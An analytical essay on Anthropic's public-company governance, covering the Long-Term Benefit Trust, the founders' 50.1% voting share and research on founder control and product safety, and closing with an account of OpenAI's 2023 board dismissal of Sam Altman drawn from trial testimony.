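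The Trust at first elected one of five directors and was planned to elect three eventually. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust fills four of them. The Class A and Class F shareholders elect the other three directors. At the time of the listing, these were to be Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president; and a person the company had not yet named.

The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit reached the same conclusion from the registration statement of 2026. The trustees would have to work through the board:

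1. The trustees conclude that the chief executive should go, and find out whether the four directors they elected agree.
2. If some do not, the trustees remove them and elect others.
3. The four directors outvote the other three and dismiss the chief executive.

None of these steps needs the founders' consent, so the Trust has more power over the chief executive than Meta's independent directors have over Zuckerberg. But directors chosen by the trustees have legal duties of their own, and could refuse to dismiss a chief executive they thought the company needed. The trustees would also have to find replacements quickly, with far less information than the company's managers had.

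The chief executive could keep some influence even if the board dismissed him. According to The Straits Times, a founder can lose membership of the Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". A chief executive dismissed over a disagreement about safety would not clearly fall under any of these. If he remained a member, he would keep his vote in the LLC, and the other founders could use the LLC's share to keep him on the board.

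Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the Trust elects most of its board, and controlled companies are exempt from some rules on independence. KSL reported that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance, where Nasdaq would otherwise require independent directors. The Trust's power was meant to make the board independent of management, but it has also allowed a senior manager onto one of the board's most important committees, although the Trust still has the final say over four seats.

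### The founders' 50.1%

The Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Each has one vote on how to cast the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore decide how to cast it. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member.

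Anthropic's charter adjusts the Class F share's number of votes each time so that it always has 50.1% of the total. If the Class A shares carry *V* votes, the Class F share carries *V* × 0.501/0.499, or slightly more than *V*. Issuing more Class A shares dilutes the public's existing holdings but not the founders' special vote. At Meta, by contrast, Zuckerberg's control weakens as his stake shrinks.

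Business Standard compared Anthropic's plan to Palantir, where three founders hold a special class of shares whose votes also adjust. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, says Anthropic told investors that its overall structure had no direct precedent among public companies. The combination is unusual, since Palantir has no outside trust that elects a majority of its board.

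Four founders make a simple majority in the LLC, but some decisions need a higher threshold. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has no more votes there than Olah, who leads a research team, and the two Amodeis need at least two other founders to win a vote. This is a real difference from Meta, even if colleagues who have worked together for a decade may seldom vote against their chief executive.

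### A contested vote

Suppose public shareholders propose ending the founders' special vote after seven years. Four founders oppose the proposal and three support it. Each founder owns 3.2% of the Class A shares and votes them according to their own opinion, as the rules allow. Every other shareholder votes for the proposal.

The four opponents win the vote inside the LLC, so all of the Class F share's 50.1% of the total vote goes against the proposal. The Class A shares carry the other 49.9%.

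| Votes | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The Founder LLC's Class F share | 0% | 50.1% |
| The four opposing founders' Class A shares | 0% | 6.4% |
| The three supporting founders' Class A shares | 4.8% | 0% |
| All other Class A shares | 38.7% | 0% |
| Total | 43.5% | 56.5% |

The proposal fails even though the owners of about 87% of the Class A shares voted for it. It would have failed even if the four opponents had owned no Class A shares. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that they cannot change the result of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

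The founders' majority does not let them make every decision alone, because Delaware law normally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger or a change to the company's charter. The founders and the four directors whom the Trust elects could therefore each block a sale of the company that the other wanted.

### A deadlock

The seven founders can tie on a yes-or-no question only if someone abstains or a seat is empty, for example if one founder has left and the other six split three to three on a shareholder proposal. According to Libnanews, if the founders reach no majority, the Class F share generally follows the votes that the Class A shareholders cast, subject to a quorum.

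The six founders own about 19.2% of the Class A shares, and their votes cancel out. If the other Class A shareholders favour the proposal by 65% to 35%, the whole class favours it by about 62% to 38%. The Class F share's votes then split in the same proportion, and the proposal passes with 62% of the total vote. In a deadlock, the public shareholders therefore decide the outcome, as they would if the Class F share did not exist.

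If one of the three founders in favour changes their mind, the LLC has a majority of four to two against the proposal, so its 50.1% goes against it. Support falls from 62% to about 29% of the total, although no outside shareholder has changed their vote. The deadlock rule gives the founders a strong reason to settle their disagreements in private, because the public shareholders gain influence only when the founders are deadlocked.

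### How much of Anthropic do the founders own?

News reports have put the founders' combined stake at about 10% in some cases and about 22% in others. Both figures can be right because they are percentages of different totals.

The higher figure comes from the table of shareholdings in the prospectus. Financial Express reported that each founder had 3.6% or 3.7% of the Class A shares before the offering and would have 3.2% afterwards, having sold about 3.4 million shares. Together, the seven founders would have about 22%, or some 1.67 billion shares. Their count includes some options and restricted stock units, which are rights to receive shares later. But the total used to calculate the percentages, about 7.5 billion shares, excludes the Class N shares and most of the rights that other people have to receive shares.

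A fully diluted figure counts all the shares that would exist if everyone used such rights. The founders' 1.67 billion shares would be 10% of that total if it were nearly 17 billion. The difference is probably due mainly to the larger total, not to a disagreement about how many shares the founders have. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* gave a third estimate, putting Dario Amodei's stake at about 2% of the company. If all seven founders held that much, they would own 14% together, which suggests a total number of shares between the other two.

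| Measure | Seven founders together |
|---|---|
| Fully diluted ownership | About 10% |
| Class A shares after the offering | About 22% |
| Total vote from their own Class A shares | About 11% |
| Total vote, including the Founder LLC's share | About 61% |

The ownership figures don't measure control. Class A shares carry only 49.9% of the total vote, so a founder's 3.2% of those shares amounts to 1.6% of the total vote. If all seven founders vote together, however, they have about 61% of the total vote, almost exactly Zuckerberg's share at Meta. The ownership figures are more useful for understanding the founders' motives. A founder with more than 200 million shares has a large financial interest in Anthropic's growth, although the founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity.

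### When the founders' special vote ends

The Class F share has no expiry date. The main way the arrangement can end is if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. This starts a 450-day transition, after which Anthropic takes back the share without payment. The whole process takes about 18 months from the day only two eligible founders remain. Dissolving the Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

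As founders leave, fewer people may hold control. If three remained, the special vote would continue, and two of them would be a majority of the LLC. Those two could then defeat the public in every contested vote. The Straits Times reported that the condition refers to the co-founders "or their successors", which suggests that the arrangement could outlast the founders.

If the founders' vote ended while the Trust's share still existed, the Trust would continue to elect most of the board, so the public shareholders would not gain control of the company. The Class A shareholders would choose the remaining directors and decide general matters. Directors would also begin to serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. Companies once favoured this system as a defence against hostile takeovers, since a buyer cannot replace the whole board at once. KSL noted that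 most large American companies have moved to annual elections because these make directors more responsive to shareholders.

In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. The provisions made some observers doubt how secure the Trust was. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post by someone who had obtained the charter from the State of Delaware, examines whether the Trust might be powerless.

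If such a provision still applies, the founders' ability to weaken the body that elects most of the directors depends partly on which shares count towards the supermajority. The founders would start with about 61% of the vote if the Class F share counted, but with only about 22% if Class A shareholders voted alone, in which case they would need far more outside support.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's case for the Trust begins with externalities, the effects a company's actions have on people who never agreed to them, whether good or bad. The general public can't bargain with a company the way customers and suppliers can. Anthropic expects AI to have unusually large externalities, from threats to national security to great improvements in health. In an ordinary company, only the shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, which gives the directors a reason to favour the shareholders'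 financial interests.

Anthropic thinks that becoming a public benefit corporation solves only part of this problem, because the public still cannot hold the directors to account. The Trust is meant to provide that accountability. Anthropic wanted the trustees to make sure, for example, that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully and not just to release them before competitors. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday business. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and phased in the Trust's powers so that the company could correct mistakes in the design.

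The argument for the founders' share is that the seven are, in the words of Anthropic's filing, "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and that the structure protects them from investors who might want quicker profits. The company offers some evidence that it already gives up revenue: it limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity capabilities, and it chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. It warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, and that the special voting rights could make an unwanted takeover harder.

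Protection from investors could well be useful. Without the Class F share, a buyer could acquire enough Class A shares to elect three directors and win every general vote. The Trust would still elect the other four directors, but it generally has no vote on other shareholder matters. The founders' majority therefore makes it harder for investors to pressure the company, including to weaken the Trust.

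But the 2023 argument about externalities does not explain why the founders should hold that majority. They are shareholders with very large stakes, while the trustees have no financial interest in the company. If the aim is to protect the public from the shareholders' interests, the Trust would be a better holder of the extra votes. Anthropic's choice makes sense mainly if the founders have better judgement than the people who might replace them. That may be true of these seven founders now, but investors and the public have no way to act if they come to disagree.

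### The objections of public investors

In October 2026, the month before Anthropic listed its shares, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, wrote to Dario Amodei asking the company to delay the listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. The city's pension funds had only $7 million of exposure to Anthropic, out of more than $325 billion in assets, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*.

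Six state financial officers made two more specific objections in a November letter. The first was that the founders' special vote has no time-based sunset clause, a rule that would end it after a set number of years. Under the existing condition, the founders can keep control for as long as enough of them remain, however well or badly they use it. With a time limit, they would have to ask the other shareholders for an extension.

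A time limit has a drawback that the officers' objection does not remove. If the most dangerous systems arrive in, say, eight years, a seven-year limit would give investors control shortly before the company needed to resist them. The company could avoid this by letting the special vote lapse unless the trustees renew it. The founders would then have to satisfy people with no financial interest in the company, and investors would not automatically gain control.

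The officers' second objection was that the structure does not make clear who can order a pause in development. Company law partly answers this, since either the chief executive or the board can order a pause. The Trust and the Founder LLC cannot, because they do not manage the company, and a shareholder proposal normally cannot compel the board to act. If the chief executive refused to pause development, the four directors elected by the Trust could outvote the other three and order the pause themselves, and the founders could not remove them for doing so.

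If those four directors also refused, the trustees could replace them and hope that their successors would act. That might take weeks, which may be too slow during a training run or a security breach. The trustees would also need to know that there was a reason to pause. A short clause in the company's charter or safety framework could specify who may order an immediate halt, what information they must receive, and whose approval the company needs to resume.

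## What does research on other companies show about founder control?

Voting rights alone don't show how founders usually use their power. Anthropic has had public shareholders only since November 2026, so it has little record to judge. Founders have controlled other companies for much longer, and researchers have compared those companies with ones whose shareholders can remove the chief executive. Most of these studies measure profits or share prices. A smaller number examine product recalls and workplace injuries, which are more relevant to whether founder control makes a company more or less careful.

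Founder control is becoming more common. According to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026), the share of newly listed US companies with unequal voting rights rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Most of the recent ones are technology companies with venture capital investors and a founder in charge.

### Votes without ownership

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) explains dual-class companies using the example of a company with ten shares. One share carries 51% of the votes, and the other nine together carry 49%. A founder who owns the first share wins every vote but receives only 10% of the profits. If a decision costs the company $1 billion, the founder loses $100 million and the other shareholders lose $900 million. Researchers call the gap between a person's share of the votes and share of the profits the "wedge", which is 41 percentage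 points in this example.

The wedge matters most when a decision gives the founder a private benefit, which is something the other shareholders do not get, such as fame or a higher salary. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) consider a decision that gives the person in control a private benefit of $100 million but reduces the company's value. An owner of 25% of the shares has a financial reason to refuse only if the company would lose more than $400 million, since a quarter of that loss would cancel out the benefit. For an owner of 5%, the threshold is $2 billion. In general, a controller who owns a fraction *α* of the company gains financially from a decision with private benefit *B* whenever the company loses less than *B*/*α*.

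Private benefits can be unselfish. Bebchuk and Kastiel also count strategies that would "move the world in a direction" the controller favours. Some founders of AI companies say they want to do this, and the formula applies to them as much as to a founder who wants to be famous.

The table below applies the formula to two decisions that would each cost an AI developer $1 billion. One founder wants to pause training for safety reasons and would give up $200 million of their own money to do so. The other wants to be the first to release a very capable model, which is also worth $200 million to them, but rushing would expose the company to lawsuits and lost customers.

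| Decision | If the founder owns 50% | If the founder owns 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training | Would lose $500 million, so carries on | Would lose $100 million, so pauses |
| Rush a release | Would lose $500 million, so waits | Would lose $100 million, so rushes |

A small stake therefore gives more weight to the founder's personal aims, whether those are cautious or reckless. A larger stake would bring the founder's interests closer to those of the other shareholders, but not necessarily to those of the public. If a model causes $10 billion of damage and the company has to pay only $1 billion, even a founder who owns the whole company bears just a tenth of the damage.

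### Why founders might need protection

Goshen and Hamdani argue that founders want control mainly to carry out a plan that they believe will earn unusually high returns, which all shareholders would share in proportion to their stakes. They call the value that a founder places on such a plan "idiosyncratic vision". Many economists assume instead that founders want control to enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense.

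When results are poor partway through a founder's plan, investors often cannot tell whether the founder is incompetent, the setback is temporary or the company has been unlucky. They may reasonably want to dismiss the founder or close the business, even if the plan would have worked. Founders and investors may also disagree when they have the same information, because the future is uncertain. A founder with a majority of the votes can continue with the plan despite investors' objections.

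Henry Ford's career is Goshen and Hamdani's main example. Investors controlled his first company and wanted to sell cars immediately, while Ford wanted to perfect the design. The investors eventually shut the company down. Investors in his second company replaced him after a similar dispute. He kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, and it became one of the most successful businesses in history. But the second company, renamed Cadillac, also did well and successfully produced the car Ford had designed. Goshen and Hamdani accept that the story does not prove founders right. It shows why founders value control, and arguably that investors can sometimes remove a founder without ruining the company.

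Like Ford's designs, safety work at an AI developer costs money now, has uncertain benefits, and is hard for investors to judge as worthwhile or not. A founder who believes in it may need protection from shareholders who would rather release a product. Google's founders made a similar argument about Android in a letter to shareholders, noting that the first handset took more than three years to ship and that the operating system needed another three to become widely used.

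However, the theory assumes that founders value control only for its effect on their returns. That assumption doesn't fit a founder who gives up revenue to protect the public, since the shareholders may never get the money back. The theory also covers any plan the founder sincerely believes in, whether the founder is far-sighted or overconfident. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder may pursue a "costly, fanciful vision" that exposes the company to excessive risk.

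Goshen and Hamdani write that dual-class shares give founders the most freedom but leave investors highly exposed to mismanagement and self-dealing. They favour a compromise in which the controlling shareholder owns a majority of the shares as well as the votes, but no founder of a leading AI developer owns that large a stake.

### Control without discipline

In a company with many small shareholders, the managers own little but can lose their jobs if they do badly. A majority owner cannot lose control but bears most of the loss from a bad decision. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that a controller with a small stake, which they define as less than 15% of the company, faces neither kind of discipline. Mark Zuckerberg's stake in Meta would count as small.

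Researchers who studied dual-class companies expect the problem to grow as founders sell shares. In a substantial majority of the companies in their data, the controller could keep control with less than 10% of the shares, and in many cases with less than 5%. Some companies also guarantee the controller a fixed fraction of the votes, however few shares that person still owns. The 50.1% vote held by Anthropic's founders is a guarantee of this kind.

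A founder with a smaller stake also has more reason to stay too long. Suppose a founder enjoys running the company but is no longer good at it. A better chief executive would raise the share price, but a founder who owns 5% of the company would gain only a fifth as much from that as one who owns 25%, and would need a premium five times as large before agreeing to sell the company.

The evidence does not clearly support this prediction. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* reports no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay longer than those at other companies, and finds little difference in board structure. It also describes recent theoretical work in which separating votes from ownership can make it easier for a founder to hand over control at the right time.

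CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware's Dual Class Dilemma* argues that directors at dual-class companies rarely supply the discipline that shareholders cannot, and gives Uber as an example. Uber's directors failed to look into the checks made before a deal that involved a key hire from Google and the theft of Google's intellectual property, although they could have asked for that information. Uber later fired that person and gave Google shares worth $245 million in a settlement. This one case cannot show how often directors fail.

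A chief executive can also dominate a board without special voting shares. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that famous business leaders have significant power over directors because people see them as uniquely valuable to the company, rather than because they formally influence who sits on the board. Some companies with ordinary shares therefore also have a chief executive whom directors are afraid to overrule, so research that compares them with companies that have special voting shares may understate the effect of a powerful leader.

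### Founders and company value

Founders who run large companies have often done well for their shareholders. Fahlenbrach (2009) calculated that an equal investment in every US company in his sample with a founder as chief executive would have returned 8.3 percentage points a year more than a benchmark between 1993 and 2002. After he accounted for differences between the companies, their chief executives and their industries, the advantage was 4.4 percentage points a year. These founders, who led 11% of the largest public companies, had already built large companies and kept their jobs, so the result is weak evidence about founders in general. The period also includes the technology boom of the late 1990s.

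A comparison like this cannot easily isolate the founder's effect on performance. If founders keep their jobs when business is good, companies with founders in charge will look successful even if the founders contribute nothing. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2009), in *Understanding the relationship between founder-CEOs and firm performance*, tried to solve this problem by using the number of founders and the proportion who had died, which affect whether a founder is chief executive but should not otherwise affect performance.

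Contrary to the usual suspicion, Adams and colleagues found that good performance made founders less likely to remain chief executive. Founders tended to leave after either unusually bad or unusually good periods. A simple comparison of founder-led companies with others might therefore understate what founders contribute. Adams and colleagues concluded that their evidence was consistent with a "largely positive view" of founder control in large US corporations.

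The method assumes that the number of founders has no other effect on performance, which is doubtful. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) surveyed 6,130 American start-ups between 2005 and 2012 and found that those with more founders were worth more, even after he accounted for founder control and many other differences. Start-ups differ from large corporations, but a bigger founding team could plausibly bring useful skills to either.

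Wasserman's main result is much less favourable to founders. He gave each start-up one point if a founder was chief executive and another if insiders controlled the board. Each point was associated with a valuation about 15% lower when he followed the same companies over time, and about 18% lower when he used all the responses. (The paper gives these figures as 17.1% and 22.0%, the increase in valuation associated with one point fewer.) He found no clear link between points and valuation in companies two years old or younger.

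Following the same companies over time removes the effect of fixed differences between them, such as the quality of the original idea, but it does not show what caused what. Investors who put a large sum into a promising start-up often insist on board seats and a more experienced chief executive, so a rising valuation may lead to the founder losing control, rather than the loss of control raising the valuation. Wasserman's explanation is that founders trade control for money and talented people. The typical company in his survey had 26 employees. Meta and Anthropic have attracted investors and staff on a far larger scale without their founders giving up control, so they seem to have avoided this trade-off.

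Evidence on dual-class shares addresses the wedge more directly. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) studied US dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. It compared each company's market value with the value of its assets, adjusting for industry. Companies were worth more where insiders owned a larger share of the profits, and less where insiders held more of the votes. The strong evidence for this came from ordinary comparisons, which cannot rule out that less valuable companies choose different voting rules. Gompers and colleagues therefore also tried a method similar in principle to Adams and colleagues' use of founders' deaths.

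Bebchuk and Kastiel summarise several later studies that fit this pattern. Masulis, Wang and Xie found that as the wedge widened, chief executives received more pay and managers more often bought other companies at a loss to shareholders. Their work helps to explain the earlier result from Gompers and colleagues but does not independently confirm it, because both studies used the same sample. Billett, Hribar and Liu examined 111 dual-class companies from 1990 to 2005 and found that those with a wider wedge had worse credit ratings and paid more to borrow.

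Research outside the United States found that where the wedge between controllers' voting rights and their economic stake was wider, share prices contained less information about industries and markets. The researchers thought this was consistent with controllers limiting what outsiders learn about their companies. This finding may matter more for safety, because a founder who can hide a poor acquisition from investors may also be able to hide a poor test result, although nobody appears to have studied that directly.

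The effects also seem to change over time. *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) compares dual-class and single-class companies in the United States from 1980 to 2019. Dual-class companies had higher valuations on average when they went public, but this advantage tended to fade as they aged and the gap between controlling shareholders' voting power and their ownership stake widened. Roddel (2018) reports that in an earlier version of the study, the advantage disappeared after about six years.

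Part of that early advantage may have helped founders get control, rather than resulted from it. Investors are most willing to accept weak voting rights when a company looks exceptionally promising, which also raises its price. The later decline is harder to explain this way, though exceptional companies often become more ordinary with age, whoever controls them. The study gives some support to time limits on special voting rights, but the limit that is best for shareholders may not be best for the public.

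Researchers have not agreed on whether unequal voting rights hurt ordinary shareholders overall. *Multi Class Shares Around the World* notes that two 2008 reviews of the evidence reached no firm conclusion, and in 2026 *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* still called the research on value inconclusive.

### Product recalls

A study of 25 years of Oregon records found that organisations with better worker safety were less likely to survive, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. Most of the research team had expected the opposite. If companies can sometimes do better by accepting more injuries, a high share price is not evidence that founders are careful with other people's safety.

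Product recalls offer a more relevant measure, because a faulty product mainly harms people outside the company. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, studied recalls by companies that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates. Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in stock options were later more likely to have a recall, and had more of them. The link was weaker when the chief executive was a founder or had been in the job for a long time.

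A stock option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. If that price is $100 and the shares rise to $150, the holder gains $50 a share. If the shares fall to $50, the holder does not buy, and is no worse off than if they had fallen to $90. Options therefore reward success more than they punish failure, which could make a chief executive less cautious. Founders usually own many shares, so they lose more when the share price falls, and they may also care more about the company's reputation.

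The study is good evidence about pay. It shows that options seemed to affect founders less, but not that founders have fewer recalls. A founder could respond weakly to options and still be careless for some other reason.

Another study comes closer to a direct comparison. Smith School of Business reports that companies with family ownership or a high level of ownership by managers had fewer product-harm crises. Founding families were more protective of their products when a family member was chair or chief executive. These are correlations, so the families' involvement may not be the cause. A family company also differs from a technology company whose founder holds a special class of shares, because the family usually has a large stake and often expects to pass on the business.

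By contrast, Gies College of Business (2023) describes a study in which medical device companies were more likely to delay recalling faulty devices when their chief executives owned more shares. Waiting another three weeks nearly doubled the average fall in the share price, mainly when the defect was severe.

These two results are compatible if ownership affects prevention and disclosure differently. An owner has a strong reason to avoid making a dangerous product. Once the product is on sale, the same owner stands to lose a lot from announcing a defect and may hope it never becomes public. An AI founder with a large stake might similarly pay for thorough testing before a release but hesitate to disclose a serious problem afterwards.

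Time in the job could have a similar effect. Mayo, Ball and Mills (2022), in *CEO Tenure and Recall Risk Management in the Consumer Products Industry*, followed 125 public companies through 307 changes of chief executive and 584 voluntary recalls from 1992 to 2016. They found a distinct pattern of recalls after a new chief executive took over. One possible reason is that a new chief executive can blame a defect on the previous one. Someone who has run the company for years cannot do this, and neither can a founder who has always been in charge. Peloton, for instance, hesitated to recall its dangerous treadmills while its co-founder John Foley was chief executive.

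All these studies have a measurement problem. As Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) point out, a voluntary recall is a manager's decision to disclose bad news. Suppose one company makes 10 dangerous products and recalls nine, while another makes 20 and recalls five. The second company has fewer recalls, but it has left 15 dangerous products on the market, while the first has left one. A low recall count can mean that a company is careful or that it is secretive, and founder control might encourage either.

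### Workplace injuries

American companies have to report many workplace injuries, so they have somewhat less discretion over these figures than over recalls. Finnish researchers compared injury data with four kinds of chief executive power. Safety+Health's *Powerful CEOs seem to be better positioned to foster safe workplaces* reports that injuries and illnesses were less common where the chief executive also had a larger formal role, such as chairing the board. The researchers treated being a founder as a sign of a different kind of power, based on ownership, so the result for board chairs may not apply to founders. But it counts against the idea that a chief executive with more power over the board is always more dangerous.

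A study led by Concordia University suggests why power might help in some cases and harm in others. Safety Solutions' *Do early-life natural disaster experiences shape safer workplaces?* (2026) says the researchers examined more than 500 chief executives to see whether living through a natural disaster in childhood affects how a person later runs a company. Those who had done so appeared more willing to protect workers, even at a cost. Their companies were more likely to invest in health and safety and to reduce excessive workloads.

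The researchers explained in Claims Journal (2026) that the link was strongest where chief executives had more power relative to their boards. It was also stronger where they faced intense pressure to meet earnings targets or where unions were weaker. As in the earlier example of two founders with opposite aims, a weak board gives the chief executive's character more influence on safety, so a careful leader can do more good and a careless one more harm. The study does not establish that founders are more careful than other people, and most shareholders or regulators have no reliable way to check a person's character in advance.

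Attentive shareholders may also improve safety. In a doctoral thesis, Zhang (2025) found more injuries at companies whose shareholders were distracted, especially where governance was weak. This finding counts against the argument that founders must protect safety from impatient shareholders. If investors restrain managers who neglect safety, a founder who can ignore investors removes a useful check. But injuries bring compensation claims and lost working days, which investors can see in the accounts. Investors might be far less attentive to a small chance of a disaster for which the company would never pay in full.

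Ownership seems to help safety most when the owners are themselves at risk. Preliminary research from the Institute for the Study of Employee Ownership and Profit Sharing (2024) found that workplaces with employee share plans had fewer safety incidents, and that injuries fell about two years after a workplace adopted a plan. Employees of AI developers often own shares, but most of the people a dangerous model could harm do not work for the developer.

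The chief executive is also only one of many influences on safety. Canadian researchers surveyed 2,714 frontline workers, 1,398 supervisors and 229 senior managers in 54 organisations. OHS Insider's *Study Shows CEOs Indirectly Influence Safety Culture & Worker Injuries* reports that chief executives affected injuries largely through the supervisors and workers below them. If AI developers follow a similar pattern, founder control would matter more through what engineers think will happen if they report a problem than through dramatic decisions about a release.

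### What could apply to AI developers?

There is little direct evidence on whether founder control affects harm to the public. The studies of recalls and injuries mostly concern pay, tenure, ownership or a chief executive's power over the board, with founder status as one characteristic among several. No study described here compares the safety records of founder-controlled companies with those of otherwise similar companies whose founders had lost control.

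Such a comparison would be difficult because founders do not keep control at random. Some keep it because their companies are successful enough to dictate terms to investors, and others lose it when growth forces them to raise money. Founder-controlled companies are also concentrated in technology, where few employees work with heavy machinery, so a low injury rate could reflect the industry rather than the founder. Researchers could use the method of Adams and colleagues to test whether injury rates change when a founder dies. They would need many companies to detect a change, because serious accidents are rare.

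Control makes the founder's own priorities more important, and this finding seems the most likely to carry over to AI developers. Both the theory of the wedge and the Concordia study support it, and it does not depend on a particular product. It also explains how the same voting structure could lead one AI developer to delay a model and another to rush one. A company that asks the public to accept founder control on grounds of safety is therefore asking it to trust a few named people, and the public needs a way to notice if their priorities change.

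Research on investors' pressure for growth gives some support to founder control. Wasserman notes that outside investors can push a start-up to "swing for the fences", which raises the risk of complete failure, and that a founder who refuses their money may reduce that risk. But AI developers need enormous amounts of capital, so even a founder with secure voting rights has to persuade investors to pay for the next generation of models, and they can refuse. Goshen and Hamdani make the general point that investors who provide money in stages have real control over whether a business continues, whatever its voting rules.

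The results on delayed recalls may apply even more strongly to AI. A faulty medical device eventually injures patients, whose doctors may notice and complain, but a model that misbehaves during internal use may leave evidence only in the developer's logs. The founder would then have the same reason as a device maker to delay disclosure, and a better chance of keeping the problem secret. Because a founder's large stake does not reliably lead to prompt disclosure, outsiders would need access to those logs or a law requiring the company to report problems within a fixed time.

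## What happened when OpenAI's board tried to check its chief executive?

OpenAI's board once had the legal power to check its chief executive, which directors at founder-controlled companies usually lack. In 2023, as now, Sam Altman had no block of votes with which to replace the directors, and they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME explained in 2024. The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the next Tuesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

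Much of the evidence comes from a trial in May 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, accused the company, its president Greg Brockman, and Altman of abandoning OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The jury heard from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer; Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, two of the directors who dismissed Altman; and Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher. They testified under oath, which gives their accounts more weight than interviews. But most of this testimony was part of Musk's case, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the dispute they were describing.

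### ChatGPT and the India test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its directors beforehand. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quoted Toner as saying that they "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge that she repeated this under oath at the trial and said it had not surprised her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things".

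Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of notice (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account matches what Toner had said two years earlier. Neither claimed that ChatGPT was dangerous, and Toner told the court that its safety was not the board's main concern (Business Insider, quoted in Slashdot, *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*).

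Another complaint did involve a safety review. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, says the two companies set up a joint deployment safety board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. This internal body was separate from the board of directors, so the directors depended on others to tell them what it had approved.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India through its Bing search engine without the deployment safety board's approval. Madhyamam, relaying a New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft at first denied that the test involved GPT-4 but later confirmed that it did. Toner also testified that she learned of a Microsoft release that had not been approved, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*.

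Microsoft, not Altman, bypassed the review in India. The complaint against Altman is that he did not tell the directors about it. How serious that is depends on how much he knew at the time of the meeting, which is unclear.

Altman also allegedly told the directors that winter that the deployment safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports this claim, summarizing an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders' accounts. If the account is accurate, this incident would be more serious than the silence about India, because Altman would have given the directors false information about a safety decision.

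### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI itself released GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, in November 2023. Some press accounts merge this dispute with the India test, although they happened a year apart and involved different accusations.

Murati testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). McCauley also accused Altman of misleading people about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. Toner testified that Altman told the directors it did not need one, and that OpenAI released the model without one.

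Murati, however, said that she made sure the deployment safety board reviewed the model. As the executive in charge of OpenAI's technology, she was better placed than Toner to know. In all three women's accounts, Altman wrongly said no review was necessary, but these accounts do not establish that the model was released without one. If Murati is right, the review took place because she checked what Altman had told her. The directors had no part in that, and at least one of them still believed years later that the review had never happened.

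Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). OpenAI dismissed Musk's allegations as resentment and an attempt to slow its growth and help xAI.

### Why the directors dismissed Altman

Toner said the decision began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, came to her with concerns about Altman. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the memo ran to 52 pages and that, by some accounts, Murati had supplied much of the material, including screenshots.

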